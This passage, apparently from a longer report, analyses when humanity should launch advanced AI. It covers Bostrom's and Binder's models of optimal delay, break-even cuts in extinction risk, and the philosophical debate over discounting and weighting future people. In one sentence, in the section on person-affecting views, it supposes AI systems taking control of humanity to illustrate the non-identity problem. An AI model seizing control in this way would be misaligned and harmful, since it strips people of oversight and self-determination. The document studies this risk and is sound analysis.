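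Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity should wait about 22 years to launch AI, until the AI risk is just under 1%. If they have a 1% chance, it should wait little more than a year and launch at a risk of almost 9%. Binder concludes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so Binder doubts that spreading safety techniques would always reduce existential risk.

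### Bostrom's calculation for existing people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for arguing that preventing existential catastrophe should be a priority, examines the choice to develop superintelligence from the standpoint of people who already exist. He compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without much better medicine.

His simplest model counts years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if:

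(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any extinction risk below 97.1%. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. Both limits depend on AI ending ageing. If AI extended the average person's remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after it, and k the rate at which the risk falls. People should launch when the risk has fallen to:

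(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the right moment comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. The table shows how long people should wait under his other assumptions. The waiting times come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from those times and the formulas.

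| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 1% a year | Starts at 80%, falls 1% a year | Risk at launch in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years | 19% |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years | 15% |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years | 25% |
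| Also, extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait before launching AI because most of the benefit of success comes centuries later, while people would lose their lives soon if the launch failed. The wait is shorter if life would be better after the launch, because waiting postpones the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate makes people less patient and shortens the wait.

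The last row reflects that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Based on studies of how people value longer lives, Bostrom assumes that the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Before discounting, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. This assumption usually lengthens the wait, but the effect is much smaller than the reduction in acceptable risk that θ causes in Jones's model when AI brings only growth.

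The best wait is short when safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, and when safety hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best wait in the simplest version is 3.9 years. Long delays make sense mainly when the risk is very high and falls slowly but steadily. Even after a long wait, the risk at launch can be far above the levels that concern most analysts of AI safety. In each row of the table, people who start with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year eventually accept at least a 15% chance of extinction.

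### The death rate in the model

Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. In a world of roughly 8.3 billion people, that is 0.75% a year, less than a third of the 2.5% death rate in his model. The higher rate gives an average remaining life of 40 years only if people face the same risk of death at every age, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now.

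Short delays therefore cause fewer deaths than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.75% and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay in the simplest version rises from eight months to roughly a decade, allowing for the death rate rising as today's population ages. This correction isn't in Bostrom's paper. It leaves his simplest comparison unchanged, since average remaining life is still 40 years, but it weakens his case for short delays.

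### When to pause, and for whose sake

Bostrom expects safety work to progress moderately until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then rapidly as researchers study the real system and use its abilities, and finally with diminishing returns. In many of the cases he tries, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

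The best delay differs between people. In the simplest version of the model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a person with ten years left to live would do best to wait about four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone with sixty years left should wait almost thirteen years, until the risk is 13%. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from success. Jones similarly argues, in discussing growth, that an extra dollar is worth more to people with low incomes.

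Prioritarians, who give more weight to gains for the worse off, should usually favour an earlier launch. Bostrom considers an exception, the view that about seventy years make a full life and later years add little. On this view, young people have the most to lose from a failed launch, the old gain little from a successful one, and the best delay is much longer. Bostrom rejects it because successful AI might remove things that often make old age unpleasant now, such as illness and loneliness. He doesn't calculate how much any form of priority to the worse off would change the delay.

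He also warns that a badly designed pause could increase the risk. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more suddenly when it ends. A temporary halt could become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system of control to enforce it. Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a leading company slowing down to take extra precautions while it is ahead of its competitors, but he notes that any company's lead is now only a few months.

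### The break-even cut in risk

A simpler calculation doesn't need a model of safety progress. If AI would end most deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to the deaths of about 0.7% of people now alive. To save an equal number of people now alive in expectation, the delay has to lower the probability that AI kills everyone by about 0.7 percentage points. This is seven times the reduction that Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume for their whole $400 billion package. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the delay has to remove 7% of it, but if the risk is 1%, it has to remove 70%.

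The calculation assumes that everyone loses about the same by dying, which is reasonable if AI would restore the old to health and let everybody live for centuries. If AI only gave each dying person another ten years, the people who died during the delay would lose much less than the average victim of extinction, and the required cut would be below 0.2 points. Separately, the required cut is proportional to the chance that the medical benefits occur, so an analyst who thought them only 50% likely would require a cut of 0.35 points.

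Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, while a delay costs them little. Let NF again be the number of future people, in units of today's population, and suppose that each of their lives is worth as much as the remaining life of someone now alive. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than:

0.7 / (1 + NF) percentage points

| Future people who count | Cut in risk needed for a one-year delay |
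|---|---|
| None | 0.7 percentage points |
| As many as are alive today | 0.35 |
| 10 times as many | 0.06 |
| 100 times as many | 0.007 |
| 1 million times as many | 0.0000007 |

A pause that lowered the risk from 5% to 4.8% would fail a cost-benefit test that counted only existing people, but it would pass if the test also counted at least 2.5 future people for each person now alive. The weight given to future people in this case determines whether society should slow AI down at all, whereas for safety spending it usually changes the size of the best budget.

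If AI would protect humanity from other dangers, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay doesn't keep shrinking towards zero as more future people are counted. Suppose those dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and a successful AI would remove them. A year's delay then has to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points more than the table shows, however many future people count.

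Bostrom's best-known argument about delay counts everyone who might ever live. As he now summarises it, *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile from this impersonal perspective if they lowered existential risk. For example, suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years and each year were equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that value, so it would be worth accepting to make survival one percentage point more likely.

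Bostrom's later work gave similarly large numbers. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at at least 100 million lives. By that standard, an even smaller cut would justify a year's delay and its 62 million deaths. The 2026 paper requires a reduction about a million times larger because it leaves out almost everyone the earlier papers counted.

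### Objections and replies

Häggström, a mathematician who says that Bostrom greatly influenced his views on AI, finds the new paper reckless. Other readers criticised it in online discussions, and Bostrom answered some of them.

Several critics objected that AI short of superintelligence, or ordinary research, might also lengthen lives, so people could wait for a safer system without dying first. Bostrom includes cases in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, and finds somewhat longer pauses at a 3% discount rate and much longer ones in some cases at 1.5%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. He agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said progress so far has been slow. Other readers doubted that everyone would benefit, because whoever controlled a superintelligent system might keep its treatments for themselves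 or use it to oppress everyone else. If only half of humanity received the treatments, about half as many people would die because of a delay.

Another objection is that people care about their children and humanity's survival, as well as about having a long and pleasant life themselves. Bostrom answers that an old person may want a delay for the sake of a grandchild, while the grandchild may want AI sooner for the sake of the grandparent, so concern for family roughly cancels out. Häggström points out that this covers only people now alive and leaves out his own concern for later generations. He also guesses that an average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's evidence on how people value longer lives comes from ordinary health decisions, so it doesn't settle the question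 either.

One reader suggested a test of how much concern for the future would matter. In Bostrom's simplest model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. If they had a modest concern for future people, and would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations, they could wait almost 22 years and launch at half that risk, 16%.

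The same reader noted that, in terms of life expectancy, a 32% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 32% of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. Most people would consider the second option monstrous, yet the first also risks ending humanity. Bostrom replied that his simplest model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that later models add other considerations. He also said that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. That explains why someone might object more to the certain killing, but it doesn't make the gamble with everyone's lives more attractive.

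Bostrom also said that he doesn't consider this stance correct or endorse its conclusions all things considered. He regards concern for existing people as one part of a more plausible ethical view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Häggström expected a defence of this kind and finds it too convenient, because it lets Bostrom make a striking case for speed and disown it when challenged. The paper is ambiguous, since it says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy but offers the slogan about harbours as a possible practical conclusion.

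Häggström's last objection is that the paper leaves out consent. Unlike a patient choosing risky surgery, an AI developer would be deciding for everyone. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. Supporters of an early launch could answer that a pause also affects people who never agreed to it, including patients who will die before a cure arrives. But those patients would die of diseases that nobody gave them, while a failed launch would kill people who might have lived for decades. A majority vote wouldn't resolve this conflict, because the young could outvote the dying and people not yet born would have no vote.

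## Moral objections to weighting future people

Whether society should delay AI can depend on how much weight it gives future people, and some economists and philosophers think that weight should be close to zero. Their objections concern two questions that people often confuse: whether wellbeing matters less because it comes later, and whether anything is lost when people never come to exist.

Suppose a government buries waste that will poison a town in 2150. If we assume that the same people will live there whatever the government does, the only question is whether their illness matters less because it is far off. But if AI kills everyone in 2040, the town will be empty in 2150, and we also have to ask whether the people who would have lived there have lost anything. Someone who refuses to discount the illness at all can still believe that those people have lost nothing. In the formula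 for the $9 billion programme, the first question affects the discount factor D′ and the second affects the weight w.

### The case against pure time preference

Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper gave economists the standard formula for the discount rate, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. He may have been less strict in private. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek quote an essay published after his death in which he says his picture of the world is "drawn in perspective" and the eventual end of all life has a present value of almost nothing.

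Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit ask readers to imagine learning, just after their twenty-first birthday, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert. At a pure time preference rate of 1% a year, one death in her time outweighs about 750 million deaths today. Anyone who applies that rate to people two thousand years from now has to accept that one death today outweighs hundreds of millions of deaths then.

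Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, rejects the social discount rate altogether. He thinks analysts should adjust for uncertainty and wealth directly, because later effects aren't always less certain and later people aren't always richer. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, similarly thinks that in climate policy a single rate represents uncertainty and wealth so badly that governments should drop it.

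Pure time preference also discriminates between people who are already alive, according to Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012). At 3% a year, a parent's lifetime wellbeing counts about twice as much as that of a child born 25 years later. A government that discounted for the sake of the present generation would be neglecting its younger members.

Consumer sovereignty offers a partial defence of discounting. If wellbeing means getting what we want, and we want something soon, getting it late is worth less to us. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) gives the example of a basketball fan who badly wants the New York Knicks to win the title in 2022 and would care much less about a win in 2030. But this preference is about the fan's own life. People born in 2100 don't want their wellbeing moved to 2026,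 so respecting everyone's preferences gives us no reason to count their wellbeing for less.

### Would impartiality demand too much?

Kenneth Arrow defended pure time preference by imagining an investment that only the first generation can make and that pays a small return forever. Without discounting, every extra sacrifice by that generation is worthwhile, because the endless series of gains outweighs the finite loss. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

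The strain is easy to calculate if every generation can invest at a fixed return r and there is no other source of growth. Under the Ramsey rule, people should save until r = δ + θg, so consumption should grow at g = (r − δ)/θ. For wealth to grow that fast, they have to save a share g/r of their income:

s = (r − δ) / (θ × r)

The table uses a return of 4%.

| Pure time preference (δ) | Share saved if θ = 1 | If θ = 2 | If θ = 3 |
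|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 49% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| 3% | 25% | 13% | 8% |

The economist Partha Dasgupta used a calculation like this against Nicholas Stern, whose values for δ and θ are in the top left. But a higher θ also lowers the required savings rate, because it gives more weight to the first generation, which is poorer. An analyst who finds a 98% savings rate absurd can therefore conclude that θ is above 1 and keep δ unchanged. That option is less attractive to anyone who accepts the studies Lashkari cites, which put θ below 1.

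Parfit argued that if we object to excessive sacrifice, we should say that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount. That objection doesn't imply that wellbeing in the year 3000 matters less than wellbeing today.

A ceiling on sacrifice and a discount rate can lead to the same budget but favour different measures. With matching units, optimal spending on AI safety in Jones's model is 29% of GDP when future lives are discounted at 0.1% a year, and 5% when the rate is 1.25%. A society that used the lower rate but capped spending at 5% would have the same budget as one that used the higher rate. But it would give people five hundred years from now about 60% of full weight, rather than 0.2%, so it might build refuges that the other society would reject.

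### Caring more about those close to us

Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps a generation may do the same. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that when people live can't affect their claims on us, since it doesn't make them more deserving or their needs less urgent. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’*, replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, yet doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status. We may likewise care more about our children than about our distant descendants, which he calls discounting for kinship.

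We owe everyone a basic level of concern, and kinship adds to it. The addition shrinks with each generation but the basic concern does not, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant discount rate breaks this rule. At 1.5% a year, one person alive today counts as much as 1,710 people five hundred years from now. Mogensen thinks nobody should accept this unless they would also put one of their own people ahead of 1,710 living strangers.

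Kinship also seems irrelevant to people who aren't our descendants. Mogensen answers that some decisions, such as those about risks from AI, belong to humanity as a whole. Two mothers, for example, might be able to save two of three drowning children only by working together. Each has a child in the water, and the third child is a stranger to both. Neither mother has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their own two. Similarly, the next generation consists of the children of everyone now alive. From this point of view there are no living strangers, but Mogensen argues that the test with 1,710 of them still applies, because we can ask how we would treat human beings discovered on another planet.

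Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, makes the bolder claim that closeness in time by itself strengthens our duties. He imagines a woman sealed in a bunker who can stop one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000. Their answer implies a discount rate of at least 0.26% a year, which is much lower than most economists use. However, some respondents may have assumed that seventy years is long enough for somebody else to stop the second missile.

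Lloyd bases the duty on the events that two people can both influence. The woman and the first town's residents share seventy years of possible responsibilities that the second town's residents will come too late to share. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that this creates a special bond. If living people had owned slaves, they would owe their former slaves a duty that no later generation could share, but this would give them no reason to favour one another. Lloyd also admits he can't yet define how much two people's regions of influence overlap. If those regions extend over millions of years, a gap of seventy years hardly changes the overlap.

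Lloyd agrees with Mogensen that concern for future people has to level off above zero. Otherwise one life today would outweigh a billion lives far enough in the future. The level where it stops falling strongly affects NF, the number of future people who count, measured in units of today's population. In the table, the extra concern for people close to us fades by 2% a year until only the basic concern is left. The columns show two levels of later extinction risk.

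| Basic concern for distant people | NF if later risk is 0.1% a year | NF if later risk is 0.001% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (a constant 2% rate) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1/500 of our concern for each other | 0.6 | 3 |
| One-tenth | 1.8 | 126 |
| Full | 12.5 | 1,250 |

How long humanity might last hardly matters under a constant discount rate, but a long future can still matter a great deal if people have even a small basic concern for future people.

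Lloyd uses a floor of this kind to question longtermist philanthropy. When he wrote, $3,500 could save one life through malaria nets. At the lowest published estimate for work against engineered pandemics, 10 cents per year of life, the same money would add 500 future lives. A donor who clearly gave distant people less than 1/500 of the weight given to living people should therefore choose the nets. But the range that estimate comes from goes up to $100 per year of life. At that price, a future life costs $7,000, and the nets are the better choice even if distant people get full weight. The comparison also leaves out the living people whom pandemic prevention would save.

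A discount rate that declines over time leads policymakers to change their minds. In a choice between saving 100 people in 100 years and 150 people in 130 years, the rates in the third row of the table give the later group more weight today, by 25 to 22. A century from now the earlier group will count for more, by 100 to 90, although nobody will have learned anything new. John Broome considers such reversals incompatible with rational policymaking. Mogensen replies that the government of 2126 will consist of different people with children of their own, so the reversal is no more inconsistent than a disagreement between two families. There is still a practical problem, because each generation will want to undo some of the previous one's plans.

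In *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), the philosopher Stefan Riedener defends partiality toward contemporaries by arguing that people who cared equally about the far future would live less authentic and less meaningful lives. His argument could excuse a person from devoting their life to people in the year 10,000, but it does not give a government a yearly discount rate.

### Who else could help?

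Beard and Kaczmarek base their own defence of giving priority to people alive today on the fact that we can't affect the past. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, joined by a tunnel that people can crawl through only from A to B, so miners in B can get help from both shafts but miners in A can get it only from their own. If everybody treated all the miners alike, those in B would receive more help. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that rescuers in A should put their own shaft first. People alive today are in the position of those in A, because later generations can help each other but can't help us.

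There is good reason to leave some future problems, such as poverty in 2200, to the richer people who will live then. This reasoning works badly for extinction, which would leave no one to solve the problem later. Only people alive beforehand can protect the generations that would have followed.

They also think it is unfair to burden present people just because they can help more cheaply than later people could. They suggest we should have to pay only when the benefits to the future grow faster than the long-term interest rate. This produces a yearly rate, but it comes from the market, which mostly reflects how people trade money between different times in their own lives.

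Beard and Kaczmarek argue that discounting hardly weakens the case for reducing existential risk. In their view, it mainly removes duties to make the far future slightly better, so survival becomes more important compared with other long-term aims. They are right that survival becomes relatively more important, but their claim that discounting hardly weakens the case doesn't hold in a cost-benefit analysis. Adding a pure time preference of 1% to an extinction hazard of 0.1% lowers NF from 12.5 to 1.1.

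### Is it a loss if people never exist?

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. A happy life that never begins is therefore a loss. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second ends human history.

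The table measures the loss in units of the remaining lives of everyone now alive. As in Jones's model, a whole future life counts as much as two remaining lives. The 1% of the population that survives the first war grows by 2% a year, so the population takes about 230 years to recover.

| Who counts | Loss if 99% die | Loss if everyone dies | Extra loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
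| Everyone, future lives discounted at 1.25% a year | 2.7 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Everyone, discounted at 0.1% | 5.1 | 26 | 21 |
| Everyone, discounted at 0.01 of that rate | 5.6 | 2,501 | 2,495 |

At a 1.25% discount rate, extinction is only about a tenth worse than a war that leaves 1% alive, because most of the future lives that count would have begun during the recovery. Agreeing with Parfit therefore requires believing both that unborn people count and that their value barely shrinks with time. The discount rates in the last two rows don't require pure time preference, since a small yearly risk of later extinction gives the same rates.

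Parfit identified the best-known difficulty with the total view, which he named the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total wellbeing of 1 trillion. A population of 1.1 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each, has a larger total and is therefore better on this view. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists argued that a theory can be acceptable even if it has this implication, partly because every known alternative also has serious problems. The repugnant conclusion is also less relevant to extinction than it looks, because it is about giving up quality of life for a larger population. Preventing an AI catastrophe requires no such exchange unless the lives that follow are much worse than ours.

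#### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Dasgupta supports a moderate version of this view by comparing two options. In the first, we save someone who will then live fifty more happy years. In the second, we let that person die and create a new person who will live fifty equally happy years. Both options add fifty happy years, but many people think we have more reason to save the existing person, since nobody misses out if the new person is never created.

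The strict version sets w to zero. Extinction is then very bad because billions of people die, but it is hardly worse than a war that leaves 1% alive. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) discusses two philosophers who deny that the loss of future lives is part of what makes extinction wrong. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks it is wrong because of the deaths and distress of people who exist. Johann Frick thinks humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. His view would add a benefit for survival to the calculation, but that benefit wouldn't grow with the number of future people.

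Person-affecting views have trouble with the non-identity problem. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two the population will be made up of entirely different people than it would have been without the policy. If AI systems took control and left humanity with lives that were poor but worth living, the people born under their rule would owe their existence to the takeover. The takeover would not be worse for them, so a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to spare them that future, which most people find hard to believe.

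We can soften the problem by saying that bringing about happier people is better but not obligatory. For example, waiting to conceive may lead to a happier child without being obligatory. If this is right, a government may give future people weight, but citizens do no wrong by refusing to. Mogensen (2019) uses a similar idea in *Staking our future* to limit duties to the far future.

The other standard difficulty is an asymmetry between happy and miserable lives. Most of us think that a couple has no duty to have a happy child but does have a duty not to have one whose life would be nothing but pain. If only miserable lives count, any future that contains one is worse than an empty future, however many happy people it also contains. Future people then get a negative weight, and preventing their existence is a benefit of extinction to be weighed against the deaths it causes. This need not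 count against AI safety, because conflict and unsafe AI development can also lead to futures with more suffering, as a commenter on the forum post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* notes. People who want to prevent suffering may therefore support some of the same work.

#### Between the two

The simplest compromise is to count possible people at a fraction of the weight of actual ones. Another is to subtract a critical level from each life's wellbeing before counting it. If an average future life has a wellbeing of 10 and the critical level is 4, each counts for 60% of its full value, and an NF of 12.5 falls to 7.5. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, since lives below 4 reduce the total. But it implies that adding many people with mildly good lives can be worse than adding a few with terrible ones.

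Broome showed that neutrality about adding people can't mean that an extra person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a mediocre life, or the same child with an excellent life. If adding a child left the world equally good, both lives would be as good as no child, and therefore as good as each other, yet the excellent life is clearly better. We can avoid the contradiction by saying that the world with the extra person is not better, worse or equally good. But preventing extinction then combines a clear benefit, the lives saved, with the addition of billions of people, which we can't rank against not adding them. The analyst may be unable to call the combination an improvement, so a view meant to leave future people out could undermine the case for protecting the living.

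An analyst can avoid this by leaving unborn people out of the sum, as present-generation estimates do. Other critics question who gets to set the weight given to future people. In *Democratising Risk*, for instance, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that most people don't share the utilitarian and longtermist assumptions behind much research on existential risk.

### Small chances of a vast future

Greaves and MacAskill, two of longtermism's leading defenders, estimate that there will be at least 10^15 future people in expectation, a figure Lloyd repeats. An action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would then save 1,000 lives on average. On this reasoning, a government could justify closing its hospitals to fund a far-fetched project unless someone showed that the project's chance of success was even smaller. Thorstad's result, which assumes that extinction risk stays high,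 would block the argument only for people who are confident in that assumption.

In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities that matter to a whole society aren't so small. They suggest that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. People wear seat belts against risks of about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. The comparison is fair, but the estimate is generous, since it implies about ninety times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline does for small budgets.

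In the same book, Greaves and Christian Tarsney distinguish minimal from expansive longtermism. Minimal longtermism holds that a few opportunities to protect the far future are currently extremely valuable. Expansive longtermism holds that far-future effects determine the best choice in almost every decision, which requires much more evidence. AI safety could be one of the few valuable opportunities even if far-future effects should play no part in decisions such as setting a hospital budget.

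Ignoring small probabilities also has awkward results. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is about 1 in 22,000. To avoid this, the person has to refuse some trade that offers a vastly longer life in exchange for a tiny drop in probability.

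The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package needs to lower the risk by only about 1.5 in 100,000, so a government that followed Buffon could dismiss all its benefits, to living Americans as well as to future people. A road-safety programme that lowered each person's risk by the same amount would pass Buffon's test, because it would almost certainly save somebody. The government could instead ignore only outcomes that are themselves very unlikely. Under that rule, a 1% risk of extinction would count, and so would any reduction in it.

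A milder solution is to limit how much value the future can have. This caps NF and leaves the benefits to people now alive in the calculation.

### Can anyone predict the effects?

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman described a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a woman's life, not knowing that Hitler will be among her descendants. Our own actions may have equally large effects that we can't foresee. One answer is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. Greaves pointed out in 2016 that this fails when we have specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones. AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make powerful systems easier to sell and so bring them sooner. We have some evidence for each effect and no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

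Longtermists answer that the long-term effects of extinction are unusually predictable. Most changes fade or are reversed, but an extinct species doesn't come back. Tarsney tests this reply in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), allowing for later events that cancel whatever difference we make. He finds that the expected-value case for longtermism is fairly robust, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of an enormous future.

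The chance that later events will cancel our efforts works like a discount rate. If each year brings a 1% chance that another disaster or a later rescue makes today's safety measures irrelevant, NF falls from 12.5 to about 1.1. Uncertainty about whether the future will be good weakens the case for weighting future people more, because it affects the sign of the benefit as well as its size. Someone who thinks misery and happiness are equally likely to dominate should set the value of future lives at about zero.

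These doubts apply much less to present-generation estimates. Such estimates require a difficult forecast of whether a programme lowers the chance of mass death over the next decade or so, but they do not require predicting what people will do in the following centuries.

### Combining the views

The table applies the main positions to the same case, with an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year after AI.

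| Position | NF | Benefits to people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 12.5 | Full |
| Total view with a limit on sacrifice | 12.5, with a cap on spending | Full, within the cap |
| Partiality, with one-tenth concern for distant people | 1.8 | Full |
| Pure time preference of 1% a year | 1.1 | Slightly lower |
| 1% yearly chance that the effects disappear | 1.1 | Full |
| Strict person-affecting view | 0 | Full |
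| Only miserable future lives count | Below 0 | Full, but set against future suffering |
| Ignoring small chances of making a difference | 0 | Possibly 0 |

Few people are certain which position is right. Someone who found the total view and the strict person-affecting view equally plausible might average the two, which gives an NF of 6.25. That is just above the 5.9 needed to approve the $5 trillion programme that pays a million researchers to leave a dangerous field. If the later hazard is 0.001%, NF on the total view is 1,250, and even 1% confidence in that view gives a weighted average of 12.5.

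Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that this kind of averaging tends to favour the total view and its close relatives when populations are large. Critics can object that a small chance of a theory being true then dominates the decision, much as a small chance of a vast future did. If they instead followed only the theory they find most convincing, they would have to ignore future people completely even if they were 49% confident that those people mattered.

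## Counting future people through citizens' preferences

An analyst who includes future people in a cost-benefit analysis has to choose how much weight to give them, and the right weight varies enormously between moral theories. The analyst could instead ask living citizens what they would give up for people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley use the term altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP) for what living people would pay to benefit others, including future generations.

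In the hypothetical country of 100 million people, the benefits of the $9 billion safety programme fell $1.56 billion short of its cost at a 3% discount rate when only living people's safety counted. The programme would pass if each citizen were willing to pay a one-time $15.60 to protect later generations. The analyst shouldn't discount that amount over the fifty years before those generations live, because citizens would pay it today and it already reflects how much they care about future people.

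### Saving alone and saving together

Economists came close to this idea in a dispute about saving. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments planning dams, irrigation and industrial development had to decide how much present consumption to give up for them. Otto Eckstein argued in 1957 that anyone who accepts consumers' sovereignty has to accept people's preferences between present and future, just as they accept those between goods. This seemed to favour market interest rates, which reflect how much people choose to save.

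Amartya Sen in 1961 and Stephen Marglin in 1963 showed that people may refuse to save more for the future on their own and still vote for a law that makes everyone save more, without changing their preferences.

Suppose 100 people can each give up $100, and every $100 produces $200 in benefits for future people. Each person values a dollar for future people at 10 cents and a dollar for a living neighbour at 5 cents.

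| As one person values it | Saving alone | Everyone saves |
|---|---|---|
| Own sacrifice | $100 | $100 |
| Neighbours' sacrifice | $0 | $495 |
| Benefit to future people | $20 | $2,000 |
| Worth doing? | No | Yes |

A person who saves alone loses $100 for a benefit they value at $20. If everyone saves, each person still loses only $100, but future people gain a hundred times as much. Sen called this the isolation paradox. A promise by the others to contribute wouldn't solve it, because each person would still do better by keeping their $100. They need a tax or some other way to make everyone contribute. Sen later distinguished this from the easier assurance problem, in which people are happy to contribute once they know that others will.

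The vote depends on how much people care about each other. If they valued a neighbour's dollar at more than about 19 cents, they would vote against the law, because the neighbours' sacrifice would outweigh the benefit to future people. Gordon Tullock made the related objection to Marglin in 1964 that future people will probably be richer than us, so a generous person might prefer to help the poor who are alive now. Tullock's objection is weaker when the benefit is survival rather than extra income.

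Private donations are a poor measure of altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP), because people who give nothing might still vote for a tax. Philanthropists give perhaps a dollar or two per American each year to AI safety. Shulman and Thornley use this gap between donating and voting to argue against the view that governments should leave moral causes to charities. Some citizens will contribute only if enough others do too, and a government can arrange that.

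### The case for counting moral commitments

In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein (2017) argue that regulators should count what people would pay to uphold their moral beliefs. They imagine Sam, who gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins from tuna nets and suffers when he hears that dolphins have died. Cost-benefit analysis tries to measure effects on people's welfare, so it should include Sam's loss, and they think his willingness to pay is the best available measure of it. They apply the same reasoning to concern for prisoners, victims of atrocities abroad and future generations. If an agency treats such concerns as worthless, they argue, its rules will be too weak and a court might have grounds to strike them down as arbitrary.

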